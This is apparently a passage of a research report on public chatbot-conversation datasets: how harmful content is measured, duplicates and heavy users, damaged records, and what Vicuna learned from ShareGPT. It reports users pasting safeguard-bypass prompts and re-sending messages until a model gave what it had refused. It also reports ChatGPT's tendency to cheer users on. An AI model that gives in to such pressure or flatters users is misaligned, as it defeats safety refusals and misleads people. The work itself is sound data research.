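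WildChat's users may also have objected in ways that this measure misses. For example, they could have left or pasted the same request into a new conversation. Kireyev examined a set of risky requests to GPT-3.5 in WildChat, many of them from repeat users. When these users wrote something after a refusal, 78% of their messages repeated the request or pushed it further. Of all their follow-ups, 41% were empty messages. Users who sent these weren't disputing the refusal, but they clearly hadn't accepted it. An empty message made the model produce a new reply, which often contained what it had just refused.

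### Flag rates and what they count

Most published flag rates come from OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for sexual content, harassment, hate, self-harm and violence. Researchers also use Detoxify, a free classifier trained on abusive online comments. Zhao and colleagues measured the first three collections in the table, and Yan and colleagues measured ShareChat. Both teams set Detoxify to flag any text scoring above 0.1.

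| Collection | Route | User messages, OpenAI tool | Chatbot replies, OpenAI tool | User messages, Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Shared | 0.16% | 0.28% | No overall figure |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Logged | 3.08% | 4.12% | No overall figure |
| WildChat, first full release | Logged | 6.05% | 5.18% | 8.12% |
| ShareChat | Shared | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

The two tools often flag different messages. In WildChat, at least one tool flagged 10.46% of user messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were harmful, so each tool misses many harmful messages that the other finds.

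Hand labelling also suggests that automatic tools miss harmful messages. For LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), four researchers labelled a sample of English conversations from the Vicuna demo, one of the sources of LMSYS-Chat-1M. They judged 7.10% of the examples toxic, according to von Recum and colleagues. That is more than twice the 3.08% in the table, though the sample covers only the first exchange of each conversation and only April 2023.

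The unit matters as much as the tool. In ShareChat, OpenAI's tool flagged 2.9% of user messages, but 6.8% of conversations had at least one flagged user message and 9.4% had a flagged message from either side. With 4.62 turns per conversation, the first two figures imply that an affected conversation contains about two flagged user messages on average:

4.62 × 2.9% / 6.8% ≈ 2.

When both collections are measured in the same unit, harmful content is less common in ShareChat than in WildChat. Comparing ShareChat's 9.4% with WildChat's 6.05% gives the opposite result because the first figure is a share of conversations and the second is a share of user messages.

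User messages are a better basis for comparing collections than replies, because the flag rate for replies depends heavily on the model. In ShareChat, the tool flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies but 4.0% of the messages people sent to it. For ChatGPT, the rates were almost equal, at 2.9% for replies and 2.8% for messages. In WildChat, the rate for replies fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models.

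### Are shared conversations cleaner?

Yan and colleagues see ShareChat's low flag rate as a sign of self-selection. The table seems to support them, since both shared collections have lower flag rates than both logged ones. But with only four collections, the shared ones would have the two lowest rates one time in six even if the collection route had no effect.

The difference between ShareChat's rate (2.9%) and LMSYS-Chat-1M's (3.08%) is within the margin of error. Zhao and colleagues tested only 1,000 randomly chosen examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the 3.08% could be off by about one percentage point in either direction.

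The difference between ShareChat and WildChat is real. Detoxify also flagged about twice as many user messages in WildChat as in ShareChat, at the same threshold. OpenAI introduced a new moderation model in 2024, after Zhao and colleagues had made their measurements and before ShareChat appeared, but the Detoxify result shows that this change can't explain the whole gap. Yan and colleagues limited the Detoxify test to languages it supports, which makes the comparison less exact.

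ShareGPT's flag rate is harder to explain. It is about one eighteenth of ShareChat's, although people chose to share the conversations in both. The mix of platforms doesn't explain the gap, because the rate for ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations alone is 2.8%. People who installed a browser extension in 2023 may have shared different things from people who later used a built-in button, and the new moderation model may flag more. Someone may also have removed harmful conversations from the copy that Zhao and colleagues used. The near absence of Russian suggests that this copy is incomplete.

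Running the current tool on several copies of ShareGPT would show how much of the gap comes from the tool and how much from the copy. Until someone does this, the 0.16% is weak evidence about what people choose to share. Without that figure, the claim that shared conversations are cleaner depends on the comparison with WildChat, which is an unusual logged collection.

### Anonymity and sexual content in WildChat

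Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat. The tool classed 5.93% of WildChat's messages as sexual, compared with 0.08% of ShareGPT's. WildChat's rate is more than 70 times ShareGPT's for sexual content, but only about 12 times for harassment and 13 times for violence. Any explanation for WildChat's high flag rate therefore has to account for sexual content in particular.

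Anonymity, which Zhao and colleagues also suggest as a cause, explains the harmful content in the logged conversations well. Visitors needed no account, so they could write erotic stories without leaving them in a chat history that a partner or employer might see. They also didn't risk losing a personal ChatGPT account for breaking OpenAI's rules. Some users also pasted prompts from the internet that were meant to bypass the model's safeguards.

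Anonymity can't be the only cause of WildChat's high flag rate, since the LMSYS site also required no account and its rate is about half as high. However, many LMSYS visitors came to test models, while WildChat offered free use of the more capable GPT-4 to people who wanted a long story. The 11.5% of WildChat's flagged messages that weren't flagged for sexual content make up 0.7% of all its user messages, more than four times ShareGPT's total flag rate.

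Self-selection probably also reduces sexual content in shared collections. People who write erotic stories in an ordinary ChatGPT account have good reasons not to create public links to them. The gap between WildChat and ShareChat therefore reflects both this effect and WildChat's tendency to attract sexual content, and the two can't be separated using the flag rates alone.

### Harm in newer shared conversations

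A shared collection can still contain a lot of harmful material. In *sharetrawl*, an inexpensive language model first picks out suspicious conversations, then a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, scores them from 0 to 100. The maintainers count a score of 50 or more as harmful, and by this standard they flagged 14,998 of 243,997 conversations (6.15%).

This is almost the same as WildChat's 6.05%, but it is a share of whole conversations, while WildChat's figure is a share of user messages. The two figures also cover different harms. The most common category in sharetrawl is misinformation, with 12,564 conversations, and OpenAI's moderation tool has no such category. Only 1,921 conversations, or 0.8% of those scored, contain sexual content. People seem much more willing to share a chatbot's false or defamatory claims than its sexual content.

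Sharetrawl's flag rate also varies by platform, from 10.4% for Grok to 2.3% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 4.1%. Grok makes up a third of sharetrawl but only a tenth of ShareChat. Reweighting sharetrawl to match ShareChat's mix of platforms would lower its overall rate from 6.15% to about 4.5%. Shared conversations can therefore look more harmful simply because a collector found more Grok links.

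The choice of classifier makes an even larger difference. The maintainers also scored individual messages from users and chatbots. Detoxify, with a threshold of 0.5, flagged 1.69% of them, while Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged 4.80%. This gap within one collection is about as wide as the gap between ShareChat and WildChat measured with OpenAI's tool, so flag rates from different tools can't show which of two collections has less harmful content.

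None of these rates measures how common harmful messages are in ordinary use. Company reports are a poor benchmark because a company may filter out some kinds of request before counting, as the AI Observatory's test of Anthropic's method illustrates. Donated histories would be more useful. Running one moderation tool on the shared and unshared conversations in Karnam and colleagues' data would show whether users avoid sharing harmful ones. The same comparison would work for refusals.

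## Finding duplicates, heavy users and other oddities

A program that sends the same request 200,000 times, or a person who asks for the same story every evening, can change a collection's average length, topic shares and flag rate. Such content reflects how the collection came about more than how people use chatbots. A few simple searches will find most of it, and researchers should run them before relying on any total.

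### Repeated prompts and templates

The simplest way to find duplicates is to look for conversations with identical user text. Suh and Chang put the text in lower case and standardised the spacing, so that trivial differences wouldn't hide a match, and then removed exact duplicates. They also removed templated opening prompts, which they identified by any seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in a dataset, and excluded texts of at least five words that appeared in more than one dataset. The table shows how many English conversations remained. Arena 140K is a 2025 dataset from Chatbot Arena, which was also a source of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

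| Collection | Route | English conversations | Left after filtering | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Shared | 54,352 | 50,790 | 6.6% |
| ShareChat | Shared | 79,453 | 75,254 | 5.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Logged | 766,545 | 415,087 | 45.8% |
| WildChat, first full release | Logged | 473,246 | 285,771 | 39.6% |
| Arena 140K | Logged | 60,810 | 57,184 | 6.0% |

The two large logged collections seem far more repetitive than the shared ones, partly because the fixed limit of 100 exaggerates the difference. A phrase that opens one conversation in a thousand occurs about 54 times in ShareGPT and about 770 times in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the filter removes it only from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Arena 140K, a logged collection about the same size as the shared ones, lost a similar proportion to them. Drawing equally large samples before filtering would give a fairer comparison.

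WildChat-4.8M lost much more. Only 225,212 of its 1,672,053 English conversations remained, partly because Suh and Chang also removed everything already in the first WildChat. But even if the larger release contained all 473,246 English conversations from the first, the filter removed at least 81% of the rest.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, trace much of this repetition to templates, which they define as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of WildChat-4.8M. The most common one, used in 200,698 conversations, is an instruction to play a character named Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Someone had evidently connected a bot to the free service. The second, used in 145,547, is a request for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Others are for sorting job advertisements, translating recipes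 or labelling names in financial texts.

Nine of the ten most common templates in WildChat appear in sharp bursts after September 2024. Removing all the templates more than halved the bursts but still left an abnormal number of conversations, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only data from before that month. Anyone studying how the dataset changes over time should consider doing the same.

People also copy prompts from the internet, so a template doesn't always come from a program. The Midjourney template is the only one of the top ten that didn't arrive in these late bursts, and many people may have pasted it. Researchers can check whether this happened by looking at when the copies arrived and from how many addresses. Deleting every template would remove real requests along with the automated ones.

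Exact matching also misses prompts that users have edited slightly. One WildChat user requested dozens of versions of a story about a news editor named Meredith Lexington, in which an ordinary scarf sometimes became a magical one. To find such cases, *AI Fiction in the Wild* clustered opening prompts by meaning, much as Zheng and colleagues had done with LMSYS-Chat-1M, but put only near-identical prompts in the same group. A user's repetition rate is then

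1 − (number of groups / number of conversations).

Someone whose 100 conversations fall into 15 groups has a rate of 85%. The rate was also 85% among the ten most prolific fiction users, compared with an average of about 42% among everyone with at least two fiction conversations.

### Maps and random samples

Searching for duplicates works well for repeated wording, but it can miss an overrepresented subject that is worded in many ways. In *WILDVIS*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) present a tool that draws each conversation as a dot and places those with similar opening messages close together. They mapped WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M together and found a separate cluster of Midjourney prompts in WildChat and clusters of chemistry texts in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The Midjourney cluster probably comes from the template that Hicke and Tomlinson later counted. The chemistry texts may be among the near-identical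 messages that the LMSYS-Chat-1M paper reports in its own clusters.

The map shows only 1,500 conversations from each dataset. A subject that makes up 5% of a dataset would appear as about 75 dots, but one that makes up 0.1% would appear as one or two, which are easy to miss. Deng and colleagues intend the tool for exploring data rather than for final measurements. Researchers can also click on a user's scrambled internet address to see all the conversations from that address, which is a quick way to check whether a cluster comes from one person.

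Reading a random sample takes longer but can turn up problems that nobody thought to search for. If a kind of conversation makes up a share q of the collection, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none of it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

A random sample of 300 conversations has about a 5% chance of missing something that makes up 1% of the collection. Researchers should also sample users and read one conversation from each, because a sample of conversations will mostly show the heaviest users.

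### Heavy users and the effective number

Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of the users in WildChat-4.8M have only one conversation, and around 99% have fewer than ten. The one-time users account for at most 2.5 million of the 4.7 million conversations, so the other 5% or so produced nearly half.

Use is more concentrated among people who write fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* attributes more than 80% of the English fiction conversations in the first WildChat to 2% of the fiction users, or about 200 people. Fiction makes up 34% of all English conversations but only 7.1% when each user contributes one conversation. The 34% measures what the service was asked to write, while the 7.1% is closer to what a typical user wanted.

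A single number can summarise how much a collection depends on its heaviest users. If user i has nᵢ conversations, the effective number of independent users is

(Σ nᵢ)² / Σ nᵢ².

When everyone has the same number of conversations, this equals the number of users. Now take an invented collection in which 1,000 people have one conversation each and one person has 1,000. The effective number is

2,000² / (1,000 × 1² + 1,000²) = 4,000,000 / 1,001,000 ≈ 4.

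The collection has 2,000 conversations from 1,001 people, but one person contributed half of the conversations. An average across the collection can therefore be as uncertain as an average from four people.

The effective number of users can also be calculated from the average and standard deviation of conversations per user. It equals the number of users divided by 1 + (standard deviation / average)². Karnam and colleagues published these figures for WildChat-4.8M, for 300 of its heavy users, and for InVivoGPT, their collection of donated ChatGPT histories.

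| Collection | Users | Conversations | Average per user (standard deviation) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M | 2,641,054 | 4,743,336 | 1.8 (247.9) | About 139 |
| 300 WildChat heavy users | 300 | 125,495 | 418.3 (974.5) | About 47 |
| InVivoGPT | 300 | 138,231 | 460.8 (531.1) | About 129 |

By this measure, 2.6 million WildChat users provide about as much independent evidence as 300 donors. The same figures imply that at least one WildChat "user" has more than 34,000 conversations, which is hard to explain unless a program sent them or several people shared a connection.

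The formula describes the worst case, in which all of a user's conversations are alike in the respect that the researcher is measuring. If they are only somewhat alike, with a correlation ρ between 0 and 1, the conversations are worth

N / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where N is the number of conversations and b is Σ nᵢ² / Σ nᵢ. In the invented collection b is 500.5, so the 2,000 conversations are worth 4 if ρ is 1, about 39 if ρ is 0.1, and all 2,000 if ρ is 0.

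The size of ρ depends on what a study measures. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users over time and found that people settle on a way of phrasing requests within a handful of conversations. Wording from their early conversations recurs 5 to 50 times more often. Their tasks varied much more than their phrasing. A study of wording should therefore assume a high ρ, while a study of topics can usually assume a lower one, except for users who keep requesting the same story.

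The usual remedy is to limit how many conversations each user can contribute. With a limit of ten, the invented collection shrinks to 1,010 conversations, but its effective number rises from 4 to about 927. For the WildChat figures that Willison lists, the Washington Post took one prompt per user per day. That limit is looser because daily users still count hundreds of times a year.

Limiting heavy users won't make WildChat typical, though. Hicke and Tomlinson found that even among WildChat users active on ten days or fewer, creative writing had a 21.6% share, compared with 3.5% among similar users of Bing Copilot. The shares for programming were 14.5% and 5.1%.

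None of these calculations is possible for shared collections such as ShareChat, because a public ChatGPT page doesn't show who shared it. There is no way to tell whether a few enthusiasts posted a large part of the collection.

### Why internet addresses miscount people

Researchers identify WildChat's users by a hashed IP address, a code that is always the same for a given address but is meant to hide it. The code doesn't reliably identify one person, because a person can have several addresses and several people can share one.

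*AI Fiction in the Wild* treated two IP addresses as one person if they were in the same state and had sent nearly identical prompts of more than 30 characters. This reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. The method can also merge strangers who pasted the same prompt from the internet.

Hicke and Tomlinson tried to avoid the opposite error, counting several people as one user. They removed addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations, because these probably belonged to shared networks. They removed only 3,099 addresses, but these accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the data.

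This rule may also remove real individuals. The most prolific fiction user in WildChat started almost the same story, about characters from the game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, thousands of times. Another user had more than 900 conversations in eleven months, which repeatedly featured the same characters and the actor Matthew Broderick. Both have far more than 161 conversations, but they look like individuals with persistent interests rather than offices. Researchers can't tell a person from a network by the count alone, so they should read some of the conversations before deleting them.

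Miscounting people distorts the effective number. If the heavy user in the invented example had spread the 1,000 conversations evenly over ten addresses, the formula would give about 40 instead of 4. An office that shares one address makes a collection look more concentrated than it is.

Automated requests may also inflate the share of users with only one conversation, which is nearly 95%. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of new addresses jumped during the bursts of templated requests, while the share of returning users fell. A program that sends each request from a different address would look like thousands of people who tried the service once. Limiting each user to one conversation would then remove most of the devoted story writers' conversations and keep all the automated requests, so researchers should remove templated requests first.

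Zhao and colleagues also released request headers, technical details that a browser sends with each message. Different headers from one IP address at about the same time suggest different people or devices. But headers can't show that messages sent from a café and from a home came from the same person.

### Damaged and incomplete records

Shared collections contain fewer scripted requests than usage logs, but turning web pages back into conversations can introduce more errors. *ShareGPT implementation* gives an example of a ShareGPT record that begins with the chatbot's turn and is missing the user's original request for a story. Suh and Chang confirm that preparing the ShareGPT data included cutting long conversations into segments. It also included converting web formatting into plain-text markup, which can damage tables or code indentation.

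A researcher can check for faulty records by counting how many begin with a message from the chatbot. Two messages in a row from the same speaker are another warning sign. Suh and Chang excluded ShareChat records in which the order of messages was unclear, and Biswas and Lin left out ShareChat's Claude conversations because their format didn't fit the analysis used for the other conversations.

Images are harder to check because message records in *sharetrawl* have fields for text, reasoning, code and analysis, but none for pictures or uploaded files. A user who asked "What is wrong with this?" may have attached a photograph that the dataset doesn't contain. A model that rates the chatbot's answer from the text alone could wrongly label details from the photograph as invented.

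Sources can also be missing from the data. Biswas and Lin found language that seemed to cite a source in 10.3% of ShareChat's Perplexity replies, but 39.8% of those replies had no link or stored source in the released data. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's replies contained a written web address, compared with 2.5% in WildChat, even though Perplexity is a search product. ShareChat keeps some of Perplexity's sources in separate fields, so searching only the reply text will miss them. The release has no equivalent fields for ChatGPT or Gemini. These figures show what the dataset preserved, not what users saw on screen.

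The makers of a collection also alter its text by replacing some details with placeholders. Half of the ShareChat conversations that Suh and Chang examined contained a placeholder for a web address or a date, and 28.2% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M contained one for a name. Researchers who count words or train a model should decide how to handle these placeholders, since a model trained on them may learn to write them.

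Several people can post a link to the same shared conversation. The *sharetrawl* maintainers merge identical links, but this misses duplicates created when a user shares a conversation, continues it and shares it again under a new link. The two pages would have the same beginning and different endings, so a search for identical full texts would also miss them. Comparing only the first few messages would find them.

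Searching for duplicates can't show that people chose to share a conversation because it was funny, impressive or outrageous. For some conversations, however, *sharetrawl* records the public post, code file or forum thread where the maintainers found the link. Reading a sample of these sources would show why people shared the conversations, at least when they added a comment. For example, a conversation shared with the comment "look how wrong this is" clearly doesn't represent ordinary use.

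### Replies that open with "yes"

This kind of selection makes it hard to study a chatbot's habits from shared conversations. De Vynck and Merrill found that ChatGPT began its replies in 47,000 shared conversations with "yes", "correct" or something similar nearly 17,500 times, almost ten times as often as with "no" or "wrong". They cite this as part of their evidence that ChatGPT tends to cheer users on.

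Most replies began with neither "yes" nor "no". If these conversations averaged 5.28 turns, as ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations did, they contained about 248,000 replies, of which roughly 7% opened with a form of "yes" and 0.7% with a form of "no". An opening "yes" doesn't always mean agreement with an opinion, since it is also a natural reply to "Can you help me with my CV?"

The count can't separate the chatbot's habit from the users' choice of what to share. The ratio of "yes" to "no" in a shared collection is

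(ratio in all conversations) × (chance that a "yes" reply becomes public / chance that a "no" reply does).

A ratio of ten could mean that ChatGPT opens with "yes" ten times as often and people share both kinds of reply equally. It could also mean that ChatGPT opens with "yes" five times as often and people are twice as likely to share a reply that agrees with them. If people preferred to share arguments, the true ratio would be higher than ten.

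Counting the same openings in logged conversations would help, but De Vynck and Merrill report the count only for shared ones. A researcher could run the count on WildChat-4.8M, which covers nearly the same months, from June 2024 to July 2025, but templates would badly distort the result. One template, used in 24,949 conversations, has the model decide whether a text qualifies as a job description. If the replies open with "yes" or "no", this one program could account for more "yes" replies than the 17,500 in the Post's data.

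Even after removing templates, the researcher would need to match model versions and types of question. The ChatGPT website's hidden instructions could still affect how replies begin. Donated ChatGPT histories would avoid this problem.

### How often users check or dispute an answer

Biswas and Lin measured how often users checked or disputed checkable answers in both kinds of collection. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat, based on 250,523 replies, and 25.2% in WildChat, based on 118,121. They counted a message as checking if the user asked for evidence, an explanation or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?", and as disputing if the user said the answer was wrong or offered a correction.

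Checking and disputing made up about 24.4% of all user replies in ShareChat and 16.8% in WildChat, a gap of almost 8 percentage points. The gap is about 5 points when counting only replies to something checkable, which made up 80.4% of user replies in ShareChat and 66.5% in WildChat.

Users may prefer to share arguments, which could explain part of the gap, but differences in topic could produce it too. Biswas and Lin took conversations with at least five relevant replies and selected the 10% in which users checked or disputed most often. These made up 14.0% of conversations about technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. ShareChat contains many requests for information, while WildChat is known for its stories.

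The chatbots and the users' locations also differ, as in the comparison of conversation lengths. Biswas and Lin also calculated their margins of error as if each conversation came from a different person, but a few heavy users in WildChat could have noticeably changed the 25.2% figure.

A language model assigned the labels. One reviewer checked 200 of its positive cases in each category and agreed with 89% of the checking cases and 92% of the disputing cases. Nobody measured how many cases the model missed, or whether it missed more in one collection than in the other. A closer test would compare only ChatGPT conversations in which users from the same country sought information from similar model versions, and would take one reply from each conversation.

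## What a model takes over from shared conversations

A model trained on shared conversations can acquire the peculiarities of that collection. The best-documented case is Vicuna, an open chatbot that LMSYS, a group of university researchers, trained on ShareGPT in March 2023. Vicuna gives long, well-organised and confident answers, refuses some requests and sometimes misidentifies itself. Most of these traits probably come from ChatGPT, so a model trained on logged ChatGPT conversations would acquire them too. But few experiments separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of sharing, and the evidence is much better for some traits than for others.

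### How LMSYS trained Vicuna

LMSYS started with LLaMA, a model from Meta that could continue a text but had not been trained on conversations. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations downloaded from ShareGPT, for about $300. FastChat, the software LMSYS released for training and running Vicuna, gives a later figure of about 125,000 conversations. According to its version history, LMSYS doubled the amount of ShareGPT data for Vicuna 1.3, released in June 2023.

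The team first converted the web pages to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks a list item, for example, with a dash at the start of the line. This kept lists, headings and code blocks, so the model could learn to write them. The cleaning script in Vicuna's training code also deletes leftovers from the ChatGPT website, such as the "Copy code" label above code and error messages about too many requests. Otherwise the model would have learned to write these too, because they appear in the data as ChatGPT's own words.

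LMSYS then removed some conversations it considered inappropriate or low-quality. A published version of the cleaning script drops every conversation in which either side mentions "OpenAI" or "ChatGPT". This removes discussions of the company and also conversations in which ChatGPT introduces itself or explains a refusal by saying that OpenAI developed it. If LMSYS used this version for the March release, Vicuna was trained on far fewer such replies than ShareGPT contained.

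The team also split long conversations into pieces that fit the model's limit of 2,048 tokens. If a piece begins with "make it shorter", the text the user wanted shortened may be missing, and the model learns to answer as if it were there.

LMSYS computed the training error only on the chatbot's words. During fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability to each token in a reply, given everything that comes before it. The error is

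−Σ log P(token | everything before it),

where the sum runs over the tokens in the chatbot's replies. Training adjusts the model to make this sum smaller. The user's messages affect the predictions but add nothing to the error, so the model learns to write as ChatGPT did after such messages, not to write like a user. FastChat notes that LMSYS fixed the error computation in version 1.1, two weeks after the first release, so the March version probably didn't follow this recipe exactly.

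### Selecting requests and selecting replies

Because the model copies only the replies, how users decide what to share matters. Suppose people rarely share emails that ChatGPT wrote, but share the good and bad ones equally often. The model then has fewer emails to learn from, though they are typical of ChatGPT. If people share only the emails they like, the training data make ChatGPT look better than it is, and the model learns to copy those better emails.

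The selection formula can describe this if it distinguishes replies as well as requests. Let r(y|x) be the chance that the chatbot gives reply y to request x, and let s(x,y) be the chance that the user then shares the conversation. Among the training examples for request x, the share with reply y is

r(y|x)s(x,y) / Σ r(z|x)s(x,z),

where the sum runs over all possible replies z. If sharing depends only on the request, s(x,y) is the same for every reply and cancels out. What remains is r(y|x), the chatbot's ordinary behaviour.

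In an invented example, a chatbot refuses 10% of requests of a certain kind. Users share 0.2% of the refusals and 1% of the other replies. The share of refusals in the training data is then

0.10 × 0.002 / (0.10 × 0.002 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 2.2%.

A model that matched these data perfectly would refuse about 2% of such requests instead of 10%.

A low refusal rate in a training set doesn't prove that the set teaches a model to comply with risky requests, because the rate also falls when people share fewer risky requests. The model then has fewer examples from which to learn which requests to refuse, but the risky requests that remain are still followed by refusals. Two training sets with the same refusal rate can therefore produce models that behave differently.

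Users share whole conversations rather than single replies. Someone who talks ChatGPT out of a refusal and posts the result also shares the refusal. A model trained on many such conversations might learn to refuse at first and give in when the user objects.

ShareGPT's raw pages contain some evidence about which replies users selected. When a user regenerated a reply, the page could show a counter such as "2 / 3", which the cleaning script deletes as noise. The copy described in *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* still has its original web formatting, so a researcher could check how many counters survive there. The counters would show how often people shared a conversation after asking for another answer, but not what the rejected replies contained.

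### Detailed style and long answers

LMSYS reported that Vicuna gave more detailed and better-structured answers than Alpaca, an earlier Stanford chatbot also built from LLaMA. This comparison can't show that sharing caused the difference, because Alpaca's 52,000 training examples came from an older OpenAI model and its limit was 512 tokens, compared with Vicuna's 2,048. FastChat also begins each conversation with an instruction for Vicuna to give "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", which could lengthen its replies regardless of its training data.

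Training on ShareGPT clearly had an effect of its own, and a small part of the data was enough to produce it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compares several seven-billion-parameter models on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks answers out of ten. LLaMA scored 2.74 and Alpaca 4.54. Vicuna scored 5.95 when trained on only 3,000 selected ShareGPT conversations and 6.00 when trained on the full set. The 3,000 conversations contained 4.8 million tokens and Alpaca's training data 4.4 million, so the amount of text doesn't explain Vicuna's lead over Alpaca.

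If a few thousand conversations can set a model's style, the developer's choice of conversations matters. A bias that affects only a small part of ShareGPT could have a large effect on a model trained mainly on that part.

The most detailed measurements of inherited style are in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Most of the examples, about 50,000, were English conversations from ShareGPT. The rest were about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, a dataset that compares human and ChatGPT answers, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots in public Discord channels.

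The conference version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024) compares the models' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. The last column of the table compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which shows roughly the best result an imitator could achieve.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
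| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

These figures are also a partial check on whether sharing distorts style. The researchers generated the ChatGPT answers for the comparison themselves, so no user had selected them. A model trained largely on shared conversations came close to ChatGPT's ordinary style, which suggests that sharing hadn't distorted that style much.

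However, these measures could miss the effect on the model if users preferred to share long answers with many lists. A model that put a list in every answer would score 100% on the first measure, even though it used far more lists than ChatGPT. Doubling the length of every answer wouldn't change the correlation.

ChatGPT's replies in ShareGPT are shorter on average than the replies from OpenAI's models in the first WildChat dataset, so there is no sign here that users preferred to share long answers. The requests and model versions differ, however, so the comparison doesn't rule out such a preference. Even if it existed, a developer could have found plenty of long ChatGPT answers without using shared conversations.

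### Confident tone without matching accuracy

A model can learn to imitate ChatGPT's style without acquiring its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues had about 70 crowd workers compare their models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without telling the workers which model wrote which answer. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. These ratings don't cover coding, one of the areas where the models were weak, because the researchers didn't think the workers could judge those answers reliably.

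LLaMA did worse, however, on factual questions with known answers after training on the ChatGPT conversations, as Gudibande and colleagues report. On Natural Questions, which covers topics found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% and the smaller model's from 17% to 10%. ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning methods in the same format as ChatGPT, with an introduction, a numbered list and a summary, but got the difference completely wrong.

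This also casts doubt on the claim that made Vicuna famous, that it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The figure came from GPT-4's scores for both models' answers to 80 questions, which totaled 638 for Vicuna and 693 for ChatGPT. LMSYS itself called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Gudibande and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so GPT-4 may also have given higher scores for style.

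Training on ShareGPT can also raise a model's test scores. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the smaller LLaMA's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose from 35.2% to 47.1% after training on all the ShareGPT data. The larger model's score rose from 47.0% to 52.1%. Both also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Gudibande and colleagues, however, had found no improvement on MMLU.

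The training settings may explain part of the disagreement. Gudibande and colleagues report a learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, of 0.002. FastChat lists 0.00002 for Vicuna, a hundredth of that. Large changes can damage a model's existing knowledge, so the training method, as well as the data, may have contributed to the drop in accuracy. Vicuna's data came only from ShareGPT, whereas Gudibande and colleagues mixed in the other two sources. The effects of these differences can't be separated without changing one at a time.

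Gudibande and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. If ChatGPT correctly answers a question about an obscure treaty, and LLaMA has never learned the answer, training on that example teaches LLaMA to answer such questions confidently whether or not it knows the facts. This would happen with any ChatGPT conversation, whether shared or logged.

Users' choices about what to share could hardly have made the tone much more confident, since GPT-4 classified 98% of the researchers' own, unselected ChatGPT answers as authoritative. Those choices could have raised or lowered accuracy, because people may share answers for being correct and useful or for being absurdly wrong. Someone who posts a link to a wrong answer may mock it in a comment, but the comment stays on the forum, so the training data contain the mistake without the mockery, as a reply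 for the model to copy.

The choice of requests had a clearer effect. Gudibande and colleagues also trained the larger LLaMA on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled Natural Questions, and its score rose from 20% to 27%. ChatGPT supplied the answers in both experiments, but the much larger mix of ordinary conversations had lowered the score. The targeted examples also shared the test's short format, so some of the gain may come from format rather than knowledge. Still, a developer who wants a model to answer factual questions needs to check whether the shared collection contains such questions.

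### Refusals and stock phrases

Vicuna refused some of the risky requests in Kireyev's study, although Meta hadn't trained its base model, LLaMA, to refuse. Vicuna probably learned to do this from ShareGPT. Gudibande and colleagues likewise found that their models wrote less toxic text when trained on more ChatGPT conversations, because the models learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does.

Hartford, who develops open models, argues in *Uncensored Models* that a model trained on answers that include refusals learns when to refuse and how to word the refusal. The model can also pick up phrases such as "As an AI language model", which ChatGPT used in many replies that weren't refusals. *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* warns developers that the data may contain "canned responses" and advises them to filter it before training.

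Logged ChatGPT conversations also contain refusals and stock phrases, so sharing isn't needed to explain any of this. If people avoided sharing refusals, as in the invented example, Vicuna would have learned to refuse less often than ChatGPT. The shared conversations evidently still contained enough refusals for Vicuna to learn to refuse.

No published comparison shows whether Vicuna refused more or less often than ChatGPT, the source of its training conversations. LMSYS would have had to give the same requests to Vicuna and the early 2023 versions of ChatGPT to find out. Even then, a lower refusal rate for Vicuna could have come from the cleaning script, which removes refusals that mention OpenAI, rather than from users' decisions about what to share. Training the model once with the conversations the script removes and once without them would separate the two causes.

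### ShareGPT versions without refusals

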